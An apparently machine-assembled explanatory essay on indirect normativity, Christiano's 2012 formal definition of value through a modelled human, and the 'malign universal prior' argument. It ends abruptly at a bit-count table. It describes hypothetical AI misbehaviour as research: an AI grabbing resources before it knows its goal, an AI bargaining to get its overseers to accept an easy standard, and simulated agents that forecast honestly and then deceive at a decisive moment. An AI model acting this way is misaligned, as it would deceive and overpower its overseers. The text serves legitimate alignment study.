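# Malign priors and the move from formal indirect normativity to iterated human oversight

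## Background: indirect normativity and universal priors

Indirect normativity is an approach to choosing an advanced AI system's goals in which designers describe a process for working out what the system should value, such as a very long period of careful human thought, instead of specifying the values directly. A universal prior is a tool for prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where some data came from and gives shorter programs more weight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, combined the two ideas in 2012 by defining an AI's goal as the conclusion that a mathematically specified human would reach. His later proposals replaced that definition with procedures in which real people judge and improve AI systems step by step. Two possible reasons for the change are the definition's impracticality and a worry that agents inside the prior could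 take the modelled human's place.

### Why values are hard to write down

The obvious way to give an AI good goals is to decide what matters and program it in. *Superintelligence 14*, Katja Grace's (2014) discussion notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls this "direct specification" and gives Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the famous example. However, people do not know exactly what they want, and they struggle to state even the part they do know precisely. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) report that many researchers argue a self-improving AI could become too powerful for anyone to stop, and that a gap between its goals and human ones could then be disastrous.

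Short lists of principles look especially weak because they leave out most human drives. Human psychology contains hundreds of these, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) represents as terms in a sum, from U1 to U245. If ten commandments conveyed the first ten terms to an AI more or less accurately, it would still act with no regard for the other 235, for example by keeping people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky considers even this scenario too optimistic, because a moral principle makes sense to human listeners only against an emotional background they already share. Without that background, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

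Grace compares the problem to dialling a phone number, where one wrong digit is about as bad as ten. She adds that the fragility of human values is controversial, and that the known failures come from a few people who spent a small part of their time on the problem. Nobody has seen what a thousand researchers could write in a decade, so these examples show only that easy attempts fail.

Even a complete and accurate list would lock in the moral opinions of the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky notes that Americans who are not very old remember when black passengers had to ride in the back of the bus, and asks which present customs will look as barbaric in a few years. An AI that faithfully served the values of the segregation era would have helped preserve them.

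### Indirect normativity and coherent extrapolated volition

Chapter 13 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) proposes indirect normativity because present-day guesses about what is good are probably deeply flawed. Designers should therefore "delegate some of the cognitive work required for value selection" to the AI, which is better at such work. One version would tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it find out what that is, with a fallback in case there are no suitable moral truths. Other versions refer to idealized reflection, the deliberation people would carry out if they had far more time, knowledge and resources than anyone has.

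The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It starts from an everyday distinction between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

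CEV extends this reasoning to larger changes and to all of humanity. An AI would act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky explains that knowing more covers cases like Fred's diamond, and thinking faster covers better plans that a person would find after another week of thought. Being more the people we wished we were means, for example, that Fred's hatred of Steve would not count in favour of killing Steve if Fred would reject that hatred. The definition also supposes that people "had grown up farther together", so the extrapolation includes their influence on one another.

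The "coherent" part limits the AI to acting where extrapolated wishes agree, though a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Wishes may never converge. In the discussion of Grace's notes, one reader doubts that any extrapolation could reconcile people who want as many children as possible with people who want a pristine environment. Yudkowsky says an AI facing too much disorder should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing. That limits the damage from disagreement, but it could leave the AI with very little to do.

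Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure used first to determine what procedure people would want in its place. The programmers therefore need a starting point good enough to recognise its flaws and correct them. Bostrom likewise argues that a superintelligence with sound foundations would gradually repair its own flaws.

Another comment on Grace's notes draws on a distinction from one of Bostrom's footnotes. Designers could have an AI carry out the reflective process and then obey the result, or they could give it the goal of satisfying whatever values the process would output. In the second design, the process never has to be run, as long as its output is exactly defined and the AI can estimate it reasonably well.

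### Programs as hypotheses

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964 as a general theory of inductive inference. Write the data as a string of bits, x. A hypothesis is a program whose output begins with x, and a program of L bits receives the weight 2^-L, so each additional bit halves it. The prior probability of x is the total weight of all such programs:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-L(p) over every program p whose output begins with x.

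*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) describes M(x) as the probability that a universal computer, which can run any program, prints a string beginning with x when its input comes from fair coin flips. To predict the bit after x, one discards every program whose output conflicts with x and compares the weights of the rest. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

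Suppose the data so far are ten zeros, and consider two programs with lengths invented for illustration. Program A has 10 bits and prints zeros forever. Program B has 15 bits and prints ten zeros, then ones forever. Their weights are 2^-10 and 2^-15, a ratio of 32 to 1. The ten zeros do not change this ratio, because data can separate two programs only where their outputs differ. If we ignore all other programs, the eleventh bit is 0 with probability 32/33 (about 97%) and 1 with probability 1/33 (about 3%). If it turns out to be 1, program A is ruled out and program B gets all the weight.

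### What the guarantee covers

The main argument for the universal prior is that no computable method of forecasting can beat it by more than a fixed amount. Let Q be a rival method, and let K(Q) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Q is itself one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with weight 2^-K(Q), so for every string x, up to a constant factor that depends on technical details of the definition,

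M(x) ≥ 2^-K(Q) × Q(x).

Marcus Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this "dominance" and treats it as the most important property of such mixtures. Suppose a forecaster's score on each bit is minus the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to the bit that came. Its total score is then minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole string, so taking logarithms of the inequality gives the guarantee that the universal prior's total exceeds Q's by at most K(Q), plus a constant. If Q takes 1,000 bits to write down, the universal prior's total can exceed Q's by little more than 1,000, however long the data are.

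When a deterministic program generates the data, a rival that already knows the program has no loss, so the bound limits the forecaster's total loss. Chernov and colleagues show that the probability the prior puts on wrong bits, summed over all time, is at most K ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the true source. If program B is the truth, the limit is 15 × 0.693, or about 10.4. The two-program forecaster above is well within this limit, since it puts 0.97 on a wrong answer at the eleventh bit and nothing on wrong answers elsewhere. For sources that involve chance, a similar limit applies to the expected sum of squared differences between the forecast and the true probabilities. Solomonoff derived the first result of this type 14 years after the original theory, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

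All of these bounds limit the total error, but not when it occurs. If program B instead prints a million zeros before its first one, it might need only 25 bits, because a million is easy to describe. The limit on total error then rises from 10.4 to about 17.3. Counting only this program and program A, the forecaster would get a million bits right and then give the correct answer a probability of about 0.003%. Chernov and colleagues state more generally that, because the prior covers so many possible sources, there are no useful guarantees about its accuracy at a particular moment. Simple statistical models of independent, repeated observations do have such guarantees, with errors that typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

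Observed data can lower the bound on future errors. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a source that repeatedly shows the same complicated picture. The original bound allows more than six million errors because describing the picture takes that many bits. Once the picture has appeared, little about the source remains unknown, and their refined bound allows only a small constant number of further errors. The improvement depends on the past containing information about what comes next, and a million zeros contain no information about the coming change.

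A finite total error is most reassuring when no single forecast matters much more than the others. Hutter extends the bounds from forecasts to decisions and finds that someone who acts on the prior does almost as well as someone who knows the true source. The theorem assumes that the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, so it gives little assurance to someone who will consult the forecaster about one enormous decision.

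### Uncomputability and the choice of language

Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever print the data. Some programs keep running without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether they will eventually produce the right output. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations to M(x), but these lack the full guarantee, for a reason Hilary Putnam gave in 1963. For any computable forecaster, one can build a sequence in which every bit is the one the forecaster considers less likely. A program can generate this sequence by running the forecaster and doing the opposite, yet the forecaster never does better than chance on it. Every computable substitute for the universal prior therefore fails to learn some computable patterns.

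The prior also depends on the programming language, because a program's length does. In a language with a built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones", program B might take 10 bits and program A 15. The forecast for the eleventh bit would reverse, with 97% on a 1. The usual defence is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translation program. If the translator takes c bits, weights in the two languages differ by a factor of at most 2^c, and enough data will make the difference negligible. But c can be arbitrarily large, and real data are limited. Preferring a "simple" or "natural" language is reasonable in practice, but it relies on a sense of simplicity that the theory was supposed to supply.

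### From a person to a model of a person

CEV leaves its central step undefined. The AI takes what it knows about Fred, does what Yudkowsky calls "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. The AI's knowledge might include a full readout of Fred's brain state or an approximate model of his mind. Human readers can follow a proposal at this level of detail, but a mathematical definition of an AI's goal needs a function that takes a question and returns the conclusion Fred would reach.

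No one knows how to write that function by hand. Researchers could instead record a person's typed answers or brain measurements and define the human model as a program that reproduces the record. Infinitely many programs will do so. They agree on the recorded data but differ beyond it, as programs A and B differ at the eleventh bit, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. A comment on Grace's notes describes Christiano's 2012 approach as collecting a large amount of data and hoping that the simplest model that fits is a good one. A universal prior gives "simplest" an exact meaning. No record can include idealized reflection, since no one has ever gone through it. The data can rule out models that get the person's recorded behaviour wrong, but the choice among the remaining models, and so the prediction of what the person would have concluded, depends only on the prior's weights.

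## The 2012 definition of value by a modelled human

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) filled this gap with a definition exact enough to write as computer code. The code starts from measurements of one person's brain and finds the simplest program that reproduces them. It then connects that program to an imaginary computer of unlimited power and waits for the program to submit a number. The AI's goal is to make the number as high as possible. Nobody would ever run the code, so the AI would have to reason about its likely result.

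Christiano wrote most of the essay while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. He delegated the philosophy to the modelled person, who has no deadline, because time was short. He argued that people who fear a catastrophe should put their effort into avoiding it and leave as much of the hard thinking as possible to someone with a more relaxed schedule.

### From brain data to a single number

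The definition begins with a record of a particular person. The record could consist of brain scans, or of everything a person in a closed box perceived and everything they did in response. Call it D and write it as a list of pairs:

D = (x1, y1), (x2, y2), ..., (xn, yn)

Each x is an input to the person and each y is what they did next. The human model, H, is the shortest program that gives the right y every time:

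H = the shortest program p for which p(x1, ..., xi) = yi, for every i from 1 to n.

Finding H means searching through all possible programs, which no real computer could finish. The definition is still exact, just as the 10^1000th prime number is exactly defined although nobody has computed it.

The virtual environment, T, is an ideal computer. H's outputs serve as keystrokes, and whatever T prints becomes H's next input. From the modelled person's point of view, any program they type finishes at once, however much computation it needs. When one reader worried that describing such a computer would be as hard as designing a safe AI, Christiano answered that T could be a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, or a formal specification of Python with unlimited memory.

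Programs that never finish are the exception. Someone who started one by accident would wait forever, and no number would come out. T could stop every program after a million years of computing, but Christiano wanted the person to be able to run computations of any size eventually. A reader suggested giving T an extra instruction that reports whether a program will ever stop. No real computer can have such an instruction, but T is imaginary. The addition would make T somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

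The person in this environment can do whatever they like. Christiano expected them to make it a very pleasant place to live and then find company. They could create copies of themselves, emulations of other people (simulations detailed enough to behave as those people would), or people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth. The resulting community could study ethics for as long as it wanted. When a reader worried that a definition based on a present-day brain would go out of date, Christiano answered that the community could also simulate the kinds of minds that humans might one day become.

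At the end, the person submits a number, say between 0 and 1:

U = the number that H submits when T supplies its inputs.

### How an AI could raise a fixed number

U is an odd thing to maximise because it is a constant. H and T are fixed, so U has a single value, like the thousandth digit of pi, and it is not obvious how an action could affect it. Most accounts of goals instead use a function that takes a possible world and returns a score. *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on delegating such questions to an AI, uses this form for indirect normativity, where U(w) is how good the writer would judge world w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

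The answer is that the people inside T can make the number depend on what the AI does. With unlimited computing power they can simulate our world, including the AI's own program, and look at how things turn out. They then submit a high number if the result is good and a low one if it is bad. The AI does not know U, but it can see that U is probably higher if its program is one that chooses well. Let A stand for the output of the AI's program. The AI picks the action a that makes

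E[U | A = a]

as large as possible, where E is the expected value given the AI's beliefs. Christiano had in mind updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were settling what its program does everywhere that the program appears, including inside simulations.

An example with invented numbers shows how little certainty this requires. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the people inside will check on our world, submitting 0.9 if humanity flourishes and 0.1 if it does not, and a 30% chance that they will ignore our world and submit 0.5. Helping humanity flourish then has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and ruining it has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. If the 70% falls to 1%, the values are 0.504 and 0.496. The AI still prefers the good outcome, because the possibility that the people ignore our world adds the same amount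 to both values. The argument fails if some other action has a higher expected value across the remaining possibilities, for example because the AI suspects that the people inside want something quite different.

A single number also gives the people inside detailed control. They could reward the AI for replacing itself with an agent of another design, so they would not have to express human values in the form the original designers chose. Christiano pointed out that they could also watch the AI reasoning about them before deciding on its reward. One critic doubted that a real number could represent all the comparisons between possible worlds that human values involve, and thought that any workable goal had to include the process of making observations. Christiano's scheme relies on the simulation of our world for this, so its success depends on the people inside identifying the right world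 and judging it well.

### Where a prior selects the human model

The prior enters through the word "shortest" in the definition of H, which selects the shortest program that matches a record of what a real person did. Everything after that follows from H and T. The person whose brain supplied the data never used T, so none of the recorded inputs resembles what T will print. The record therefore cannot distinguish between the programs that match it, and length alone determines which one is used to define value.

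Christiano has described the human model as the simplest one consistent with the observed behaviour, so the definition uses a single best program. A universal prior, by contrast, gives a weighted mixture of programs. Suppose that the two shortest programs matching the data have lengths of 1,000 and 1,003 bits, and ignore the rest. (A real human model would be far longer.) Their weights differ by a factor of 2^3 = 8. A mixture would give the first program 8/9 of the weight and the second 1/9, and one could define the goal as the average of their two numbers:

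U(mixture) = 8/9 × U(first) + 1/9 × U(second).

Christiano's rule gives all the influence to the shortest program. This is an advantage if that program faithfully models the person, because its rivals then have no influence. But if the shortest program is not faithful, the person has no influence, even though the faithful model is only three bits longer. Both rules rank programs by length, so switching rules changes how serious a mistake is without removing its cause.

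More data should help up to a point. Some people argued that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong simulation of a brain would behave very differently from the original. Christiano replied that this makes a person easier to specify, because a model with a small error soon makes a wrong prediction and the data rule it out. By comparison, he said, flipping random bits in a computer would stop it from working properly, but that is no obstacle to predicting a computer whose bits nobody flips. His reply works well for models that are wrong by accident, but not for a program that predicts every recorded response correctly and differs only in T.

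Christiano knew of such programs when he published the definition. Four months earlier, in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), he had warned that the simplest account of a person's behaviour might describe a whole universe, or another agent simulating the person.

Priors appear in two other parts of the scheme. The AI needs one to learn about its surroundings, and the people inside T may use one to find our world among all those they could simulate. Mistakes in these priors can be corrected. The people inside T have unlimited time to notice that their prior is bad, and one reader suggested that the AI could ask them which prior it should use. Another reader agreed, but added that the AI must start with principles good enough to allow fundamental correction later. H cannot be repaired in this way, because H would have to make the repair.

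### A goal that is "not terrible"

Christiano called the definition an inadequate answer to the problem of controlling AI, but believed it was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar. A goal meets this bar if pursuing it without caveats or restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

The bar is low, but meeting it was notable because the goals in the previous section did not. An AI that maximises the number of smiles, or follows ten commandments and ignores everything else, would go wrong in obvious ways. CEV has no such obvious flaw, but nobody can write it as code. The 2012 definition avoids both problems. To show that it would lead to disaster, a critic has to explain why a particular person with unlimited time, company and computing power would approve of that disaster.

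Christiano also argued that the AI would behave tolerably before it knew what U was. The AI cannot work out U exactly, but it can have reasonable beliefs about it, as people do. People who read the definition suspect that torture would lower U. An AI that can follow any reasoning people can follow will suspect the same, and will avoid torture.

The word "obviously" in this standard means only that nobody had shown by 2012 that the goal would end badly, which is much weaker than a reason to expect it to end well. Christiano told readers at the time that they would not want to run an AI with these values. He thought the proposal was useful because it was exact, so people could state concrete objections and then work on them. One critic thought that even this was a distraction. He argued that people should solve the philosophical problems themselves, and that handing them to imaginary researchers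 on imaginary hardware was like building a city on the moon to work on global warming.

*Superintelligence 21*, a set of discussion notes on value learning, later listed the proposal's feasibility as a research topic. A separate entry covered a newer proposal by Christiano that avoids learning values.

### Whether an AI could reason about the definition

The argument about torture assumes that an AI can draw the same conclusions about U as its designers. One reader tested this assumption with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a file but practically impossible to turn back into the file. Suppose the designers replace the brain data D in the definition with its fingerprint. The definition then begins with a brute-force search for the data that have this fingerprint and continues as before. If the fingerprint is long enough to rule out accidental matches,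 the search recovers D, so H is the same program and U is the same number.

Torture is therefore as bad under the new definition as under the old one. The designers know this because they know where the fingerprint came from. An AI that has only the formula sees the fingerprint as a meaningless string and cannot tell that the definition concerns a human. So two agents with equal reasoning ability can reach very different conclusions about the same U, and the claim that the AI can follow any reasoning its designers can follow needs separate support.

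In the essay, Christiano allowed for an AI that cannot follow the designers' reasoning. He argued that humans are good at predicting other humans, and that an AI that recognises this can use their models, either by reasoning in a similar way or by asking them. The critic objected that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could reason like one. He found it implausible that an early AI could get such a model from brain scans, even with a hundred times the computing power that an ordinary brain emulation needs. He also wondered what the AI would ask, and how anyone would answer, given that nobody can define "torture" formally.

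The last point is weaker than the others, since people discuss torture in ordinary language without a formal definition. But an AI able to understand their answers already knows a lot about people. Christiano's suggestion therefore works for an AI with a good general understanding of the world, but the objection still applies to an AI that doesn't have one yet. In both versions of the definition, the AI also has to treat facts about history, such as whose brain the designers scanned, as evidence about a mathematical constant. Christiano was unsure that it would. He said the AI would need to realise what is basically going on in the definition, and a decade later he still regarded its ability to reason about the definition as a basic concern.

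Christiano had a related doubt about how the AI would form the beliefs about the physical world that it needs to build anything. If it assumes that a universal prior generated its environment, it might conclude that it lives in a simulation run by someone with strange motives. He expected a properly formulated decision theory to avoid this, though he gave no argument that one would. He also thought that if it did not, researchers would have to face the problem anyway.

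### Whether the person would stay sane

Christiano's essay opens with an informal example in which a person thinks about a question for 100 years. A reader asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on a moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. He might become resentful, develop a mental illness after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulation of his brain would react the same way. The designers could not simply remove the parts responsible for boredom and resentment, and entertainment might distract him or alter his values. If the simulation ended as soon as he answered, he might think mostly about his approaching death.

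Christiano replied that the example leaves out the unlimited computer, and that a person who can create any surroundings and any companions is not in solitary confinement. He accepted that the person's values might change in other ways. Someone with a seemingly infinite computer will soon realise that they are in a hypothetical situation, and he thought this discovery would change his own view of how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

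His answer removes the problem of deprivation but creates one of excess. The reader pointed out that the person has to build their surroundings from nothing, so small early decisions could greatly affect everything that follows, and the process of building might change the person as much as an untested psychedelic drug. Pleasure would also be unlimited, so a person might begin innocently by making an attractive companion and then put off the task forever. Another critic thought the plan required too much of one individual, who would have to create other people, organise them into a productive society, and keep everyone's values stable, including their own, while still learning how to do any of this.

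These objections concern the first months more than the later millennia. A stable community of thoughtful people might well handle problems that would defeat one frightened person, so much depends on whether the first person gets as far as forming one. The choice of person matters too, since a village fool would presumably fail, and nobody could say how much more capable the person would need to be. Designers could choose someone patient, train them and give them a written plan before recording the data. They could also test parts of the arrangement on volunteers, as the reader who raised the problem of confinement suggested. But no test could come close to the real conditions, because no volunteer can have an unlimited computer.

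The people inside could reconstruct Earth by running every possible world and picking out the right one, but some of those worlds would contain enormous suffering. A decent person might refuse to create them, and someone willing to do so might be a poor choice for deciding humanity's future. The people inside would then need a way to find our world without causing such suffering, or they could not make their number depend on what happens in it.

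### Whether the AI could influence the answer

The AI wants U to be high, and the people inside T decide on U partly by thinking about the AI. One reader worried that the AI might behave in a way that leads them to choose a standard that is easy to satisfy. For example, it might do useful work only for people who promise it a score close to 1. People inside T who simulate the AI would discover this and might accept the terms. At first the reader considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the hypothetical human is supposed to produce.

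The reply was that H and T receive no input from the AI, so the AI can affect the people inside only if they choose to simulate it or reason about it. They can refuse until they understand it thoroughly. They need the same caution with any other dangerous program, because an unlimited computer would make it easy to create a hostile superintelligence by accident. The reader accepted that his objection did not raise a separate problem.

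The precaution has to end eventually. Christiano noted that the people inside would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because they control it by making the number depend on its behaviour. They would then have a considerable advantage, since they could study the AI's code for a billion years before running it, while the AI would have to reason about them with the limited hardware of our world. The safeguard therefore depends on how well they judge when they are ready.

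The same reader later described the scheme as a trade. The AI has power over our world but cares only about a number that the people inside T control. Those people want our world to have a good future but can't act on it directly, so they give the AI the number it wants in return for that future. If human values turn out to be largely selfish, the modelled people may realise this, stop caring about our world and use the AI to benefit themselves. That would leave nothing for the biological humans who built the AI, even though it would still be pursuing the goal they gave it.

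### Whether the AI would do damage first

An AI with this goal starts work long before it has a good estimate of U. One reader compared the proposal with a simpler design, in which an AI simulates a team of researchers for a fixed number of steps and then hands control of the world to whatever they produced. Until the handover, the AI would aim to complete the simulation and would have no reason to protect anyone outside it. Christiano found it hard to define an AI that "yields control", and regarded his own proposal as the default way of trying to build one.

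His version does not require the AI to run the simulation, but an AI might decide that running it was the best way to learn about U. The computation is so large that it could use up all the matter and energy within reach and still not finish. Critics described such a system as eventually friendly. Its goal is correct, but the definition is so complicated that the system may first go through a long, and in the worst case endless, phase of gathering resources to everyone's detriment.

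One defence was that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would help it to raise U would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything valuable. But the second conclusion is harder to reach. An AI can see the value of resources without knowing anything about people, because resources are useful for almost any goal. To see the value of sparing people, it must know something about what H would want. If killing people gained the AI nothing, even a slight suspicion that U depends on human survival would be enough for it to spare them. The suspicion would have to be stronger if their land and energy were very useful to it.

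The reader who offered this defence was more worried that, with a realistic amount of computing power, the AI would not manage to do anything. This would be safe but useless, and would result from the same ignorance about U. He also observed that CEV might be just as destructive at first, since its definition is no simpler. The reply was that designers who had solved more of the problem beforehand would have some technical understanding of human values when they switched the AI on, and could use it to restrain the system in the meantime. The 2012 definition provides no such guidance, because all of its information about human values must come from H's behaviour.

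## How a model of a human could be captured

A predictor can be captured without anyone breaking into a computer. A universal prior includes every program, and some programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants of those universes may have reasons to forecast our data well. If such a program becomes the leading hypothesis about a person, its inhabitants decide what the modeled person does in situations that nobody has recorded. Christiano described early forms of the problem in 2011 and the full mechanism in 2016.

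### The shortest description of a person

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, posted on 15 December 2011, Christiano discussed attempts to specify a human mathematically. These often rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Even without a hostile agent, the shortest program that reproduces a record of what a person did may not isolate anything about the person. If our universe is deterministic and has simple laws, that program may consist of those laws, the starting state of the universe and directions for finding the person.

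That would be enough to ruin a definition that places the person in new surroundings. The program could ignore its inputs, replay history and print what the person did at each moment. It would match the whole record, because the recorded inputs belong to the same history. Code for handling inputs would only make the program longer. When the designers connected it to an imaginary computer, it would keep printing what the person did next in ordinary life, whatever the computer displayed.

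Another hazard is that a much more powerful agent might be simulating the person. It could run the person's experiment in advance to see the result, and if it could also alter the person's surroundings, it could control the result without the person noticing. An agent might also realise that others are trying to specify its behaviour, and act to shape what they find. Christiano thought a different measure of complexity might remove some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

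*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) compares four programs that predict what a person will type. One simulates the person's immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, a third our universe from its beginning, and the fourth a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. Simulating a room takes far less computing than simulating a universe, but the universal prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time, and the beginning of the universe may have a shorter description than a room with a person in it. A program that simulates the universe must also specify where to find that person's keyboard, which could add a lot of length.

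The program that goes through another universe could be the shortest, even though it seems roundabout. Xu illustrates this with an invented version of the Python programming language, in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Python also has a command, exec, that runs the text inside quotation marks as an ordinary program, and using it takes 66 characters. Longer programs save much more, because only the four letters of exec need repeating. Nearly every short program in this language would therefore run ordinary Python and lose any security features of the new language. Similarly, the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour may simulate a universe that is simpler than ours and contains a simulation of ours.

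### Life inside short programs

Christiano's *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) begins with a scenario in which people condition a universal prior on a camera's recording and use the forecasts to make economically important decisions. The intended hypothesis describes our physics and then picks out the camera by specifying where it is, how it moves and how it turns light into bits. This description is short compared with existing compression software, but long enough that some other program might be shorter.

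Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can run rich physical universes. If such a universe runs long enough, agents with preferences will probably evolve somewhere in it and gradually extend their control. The program contains only the universe's laws and starting state, so it does not need to describe the agents.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu takes the smallest figure, adds 8 bytes for an 8-by-8 starting pattern and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals, and gets 16 bytes. Allowing for error, Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu estimates that the data available at an important decision would contain at least a million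 bytes.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. An 8-by-8 grid has 2^64 possible patterns, and nobody has shown that any of them leads to intelligent life. The nearest evidence Xu offers is a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game. The comparison with a million bytes is also weaker than it looks, because a short program can produce a lot of data. The argument depends on whether the program is shorter than the intended hypothesis, and nobody knows how long that hypothesis is.

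The inhabitants also need a motive. If they discover that their physics has a very short description, they can infer that anyone using a universal prior gives their universe noticeable weight. Their behaviour then affects forecasts, and therefore decisions, in worlds they could never visit. In Xu's example, people are deciding which program to write and run next, and a well-chosen forecast could lead them to run one that recreates the inhabitants in our world.

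Christiano later retold the argument as a story about our descendants, who discover that a 22-state Turing machine describes all of physics. Because Turing machines are a product of computer science, they would wonder whether they exist mainly in the imagination of someone thinking about a universal prior. If they could bring about more of what they value in another world, they might spend a tiny fraction of their resources on trying.

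Most civilisations may never do this, and Christiano allows for that by converting probabilities into program length. If a civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a strategy, that adds about 10 bits to the program, because 2^-10 is about 1/1,000. A 1% chance adds about 7 bits.

### Choosing an output channel

A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for turning some part of that universe into a string of bits. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if not. People could control the output by moving iron. But the rule is long, so the program has very little weight.

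The inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot see which rule is used to read bits from it, and they never find out whether their attempts to influence those bits worked. But they can estimate which rules are short. Christiano expects them to work out the shortest description of their universe in many languages, and then the shortest rules for reading bits from it. In the Game of Life, for example, Xu suggests that a rule for reading a cell that was alive at the start is shorter than a rule for reading some other cell. A rule's weight falls so quickly with its length that a few short rules could provide much of the available influence. The inhabitants could target many rules at once and would need to control only small regions of space.

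Life takes a long time to evolve, so the program must not start reading too early. It could wait for an enormous number of steps, which adds little to its length if the number is easy to describe, like 10^1000. A commenter on a later reconstruction of the argument suggested that the program could instead start reading after a particular short sequence that never appears naturally, so the inhabitants could think for as long as they liked before producing it. The intended hypothesis also needs a starting rule, because the camera did not exist for most of our universe's history.

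Christiano believes the inhabitants have a large advantage here. People who install a camera put it where it is useful to them, without considering how easily a program could point to it. The inhabitants would look for the easiest place to point to among those they can control. To illustrate, Christiano uses made-up figures in which one reading rule in 2^1000 picks out a given camera on Earth, while one in 2^600 picks out the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that could control those events would then have a 400-bit advantage over the camera.

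### Matching the data until a decisive moment

The inhabitants can influence a forecast only if their program has matched all the data so far. They therefore look for worlds in which people use a universal prior to make important decisions, simulate those worlds, and copy the data that the people give to their predictors. In Christiano's later version, they do this for a large sample of civilisations and favour the cases in which a false forecast would benefit them most. This computation does not lengthen the program.

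The eventual deception doesn't make the program longer either because, as Xu points out, the inhabitants themselves decide to lie after years of honest forecasts. The code specifies only their physics, their starting state and the output rule, and it would be exactly as long if they remained honest forever. By contrast, program B from the first section, which prints ten zeros and then ones, is longer than program A because its code includes the switch.

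Christiano expects some civilisations to forecast accurately forever, but he thinks most would eventually distort a forecast to serve their aims. Doing so reduces their influence, because their program loses its weight when the true data arrive, so they have a reason to wait for a decision that justifies the loss. The guarantees for the universal prior do not rule this out, because they limit the total error but not its timing.

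More data would not generally help the intended hypothesis to catch up. Let q be the distribution of all the sequences that people anywhere give to a universal prior when making important decisions. Averaged over those cases, no forecaster r can score better than q, because q gives every sequence its true frequency:

average of log q(x) ≥ average of log r(x), with x drawn from q.

Inhabitants who reproduce q will therefore tend to keep or increase their share of the prior as data accumulate. This holds only on average, so the intended hypothesis could still gain share in a particular case, and the inhabitants may estimate q badly. Their initial share also matters. Christiano found it plausible that, once we exclude programs that do nothing interesting, this share exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, which correspond to penalties of about 20 and 30 bits.

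### The anthropic update

The inhabitants can also use a fact that the intended hypothesis leaves out. Their signal has an effect only if someone is consulting a universal prior, the prior's language makes their universe simple, and the forecast affects something important. So they can concentrate on sequences that meet these conditions. The advantage this gives them is called the anthropic update.

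Suppose, for example, that cameras around the universe produce 1,024 different recordings, all equally hard to locate, and people use only four of them to make important decisions. The intended hypothesis needs 10 bits to pick out one of those four from all 1,024. The inhabitants can work out which four matter and then need only 2 bits to choose among them. Their 8-bit advantage comes from doing the search themselves, so the program does not have to specify which recordings matter. In Christiano's own illustration, one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, and the saving is about 50 bits.

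Xu makes rough guesses about two parts of the update. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior whose language suits a given civilisation, which would save the civilisation 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important, the civilisation would save another 10 bits. Together, these savings would multiply the civilisation's weight in the cases it cares about by between a billion and a trillion. Xu considers the figure for decisions conservative but is unsure about the figure for languages.

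Changing to another language would not obviously solve the problem. Whichever language people choose, some universes will be especially simple in it, and the inhabitants of those universes will have the most reason to target the people who chose it.

The intended hypothesis, physics plus a location, contains nothing about what people will do with the forecast. A program without any inhabitants could make the anthropic update by searching directly for important uses of the prior. It would need a description of the prior, which Christiano expects to take many more bits than describing a simple universe, though critics dispute this step.

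### An illustrative bit count

The following invented lengths compare the intended model of a person with a rival program that contains agents, assuming both reproduce the full record.

| Part of the program | Intended model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting state | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Location of the person | 150 bits | none |
| Output channel | none | 40 bits |
| Choice of target | none | 60 bits |
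| Total | 350 bits | 300 bits |

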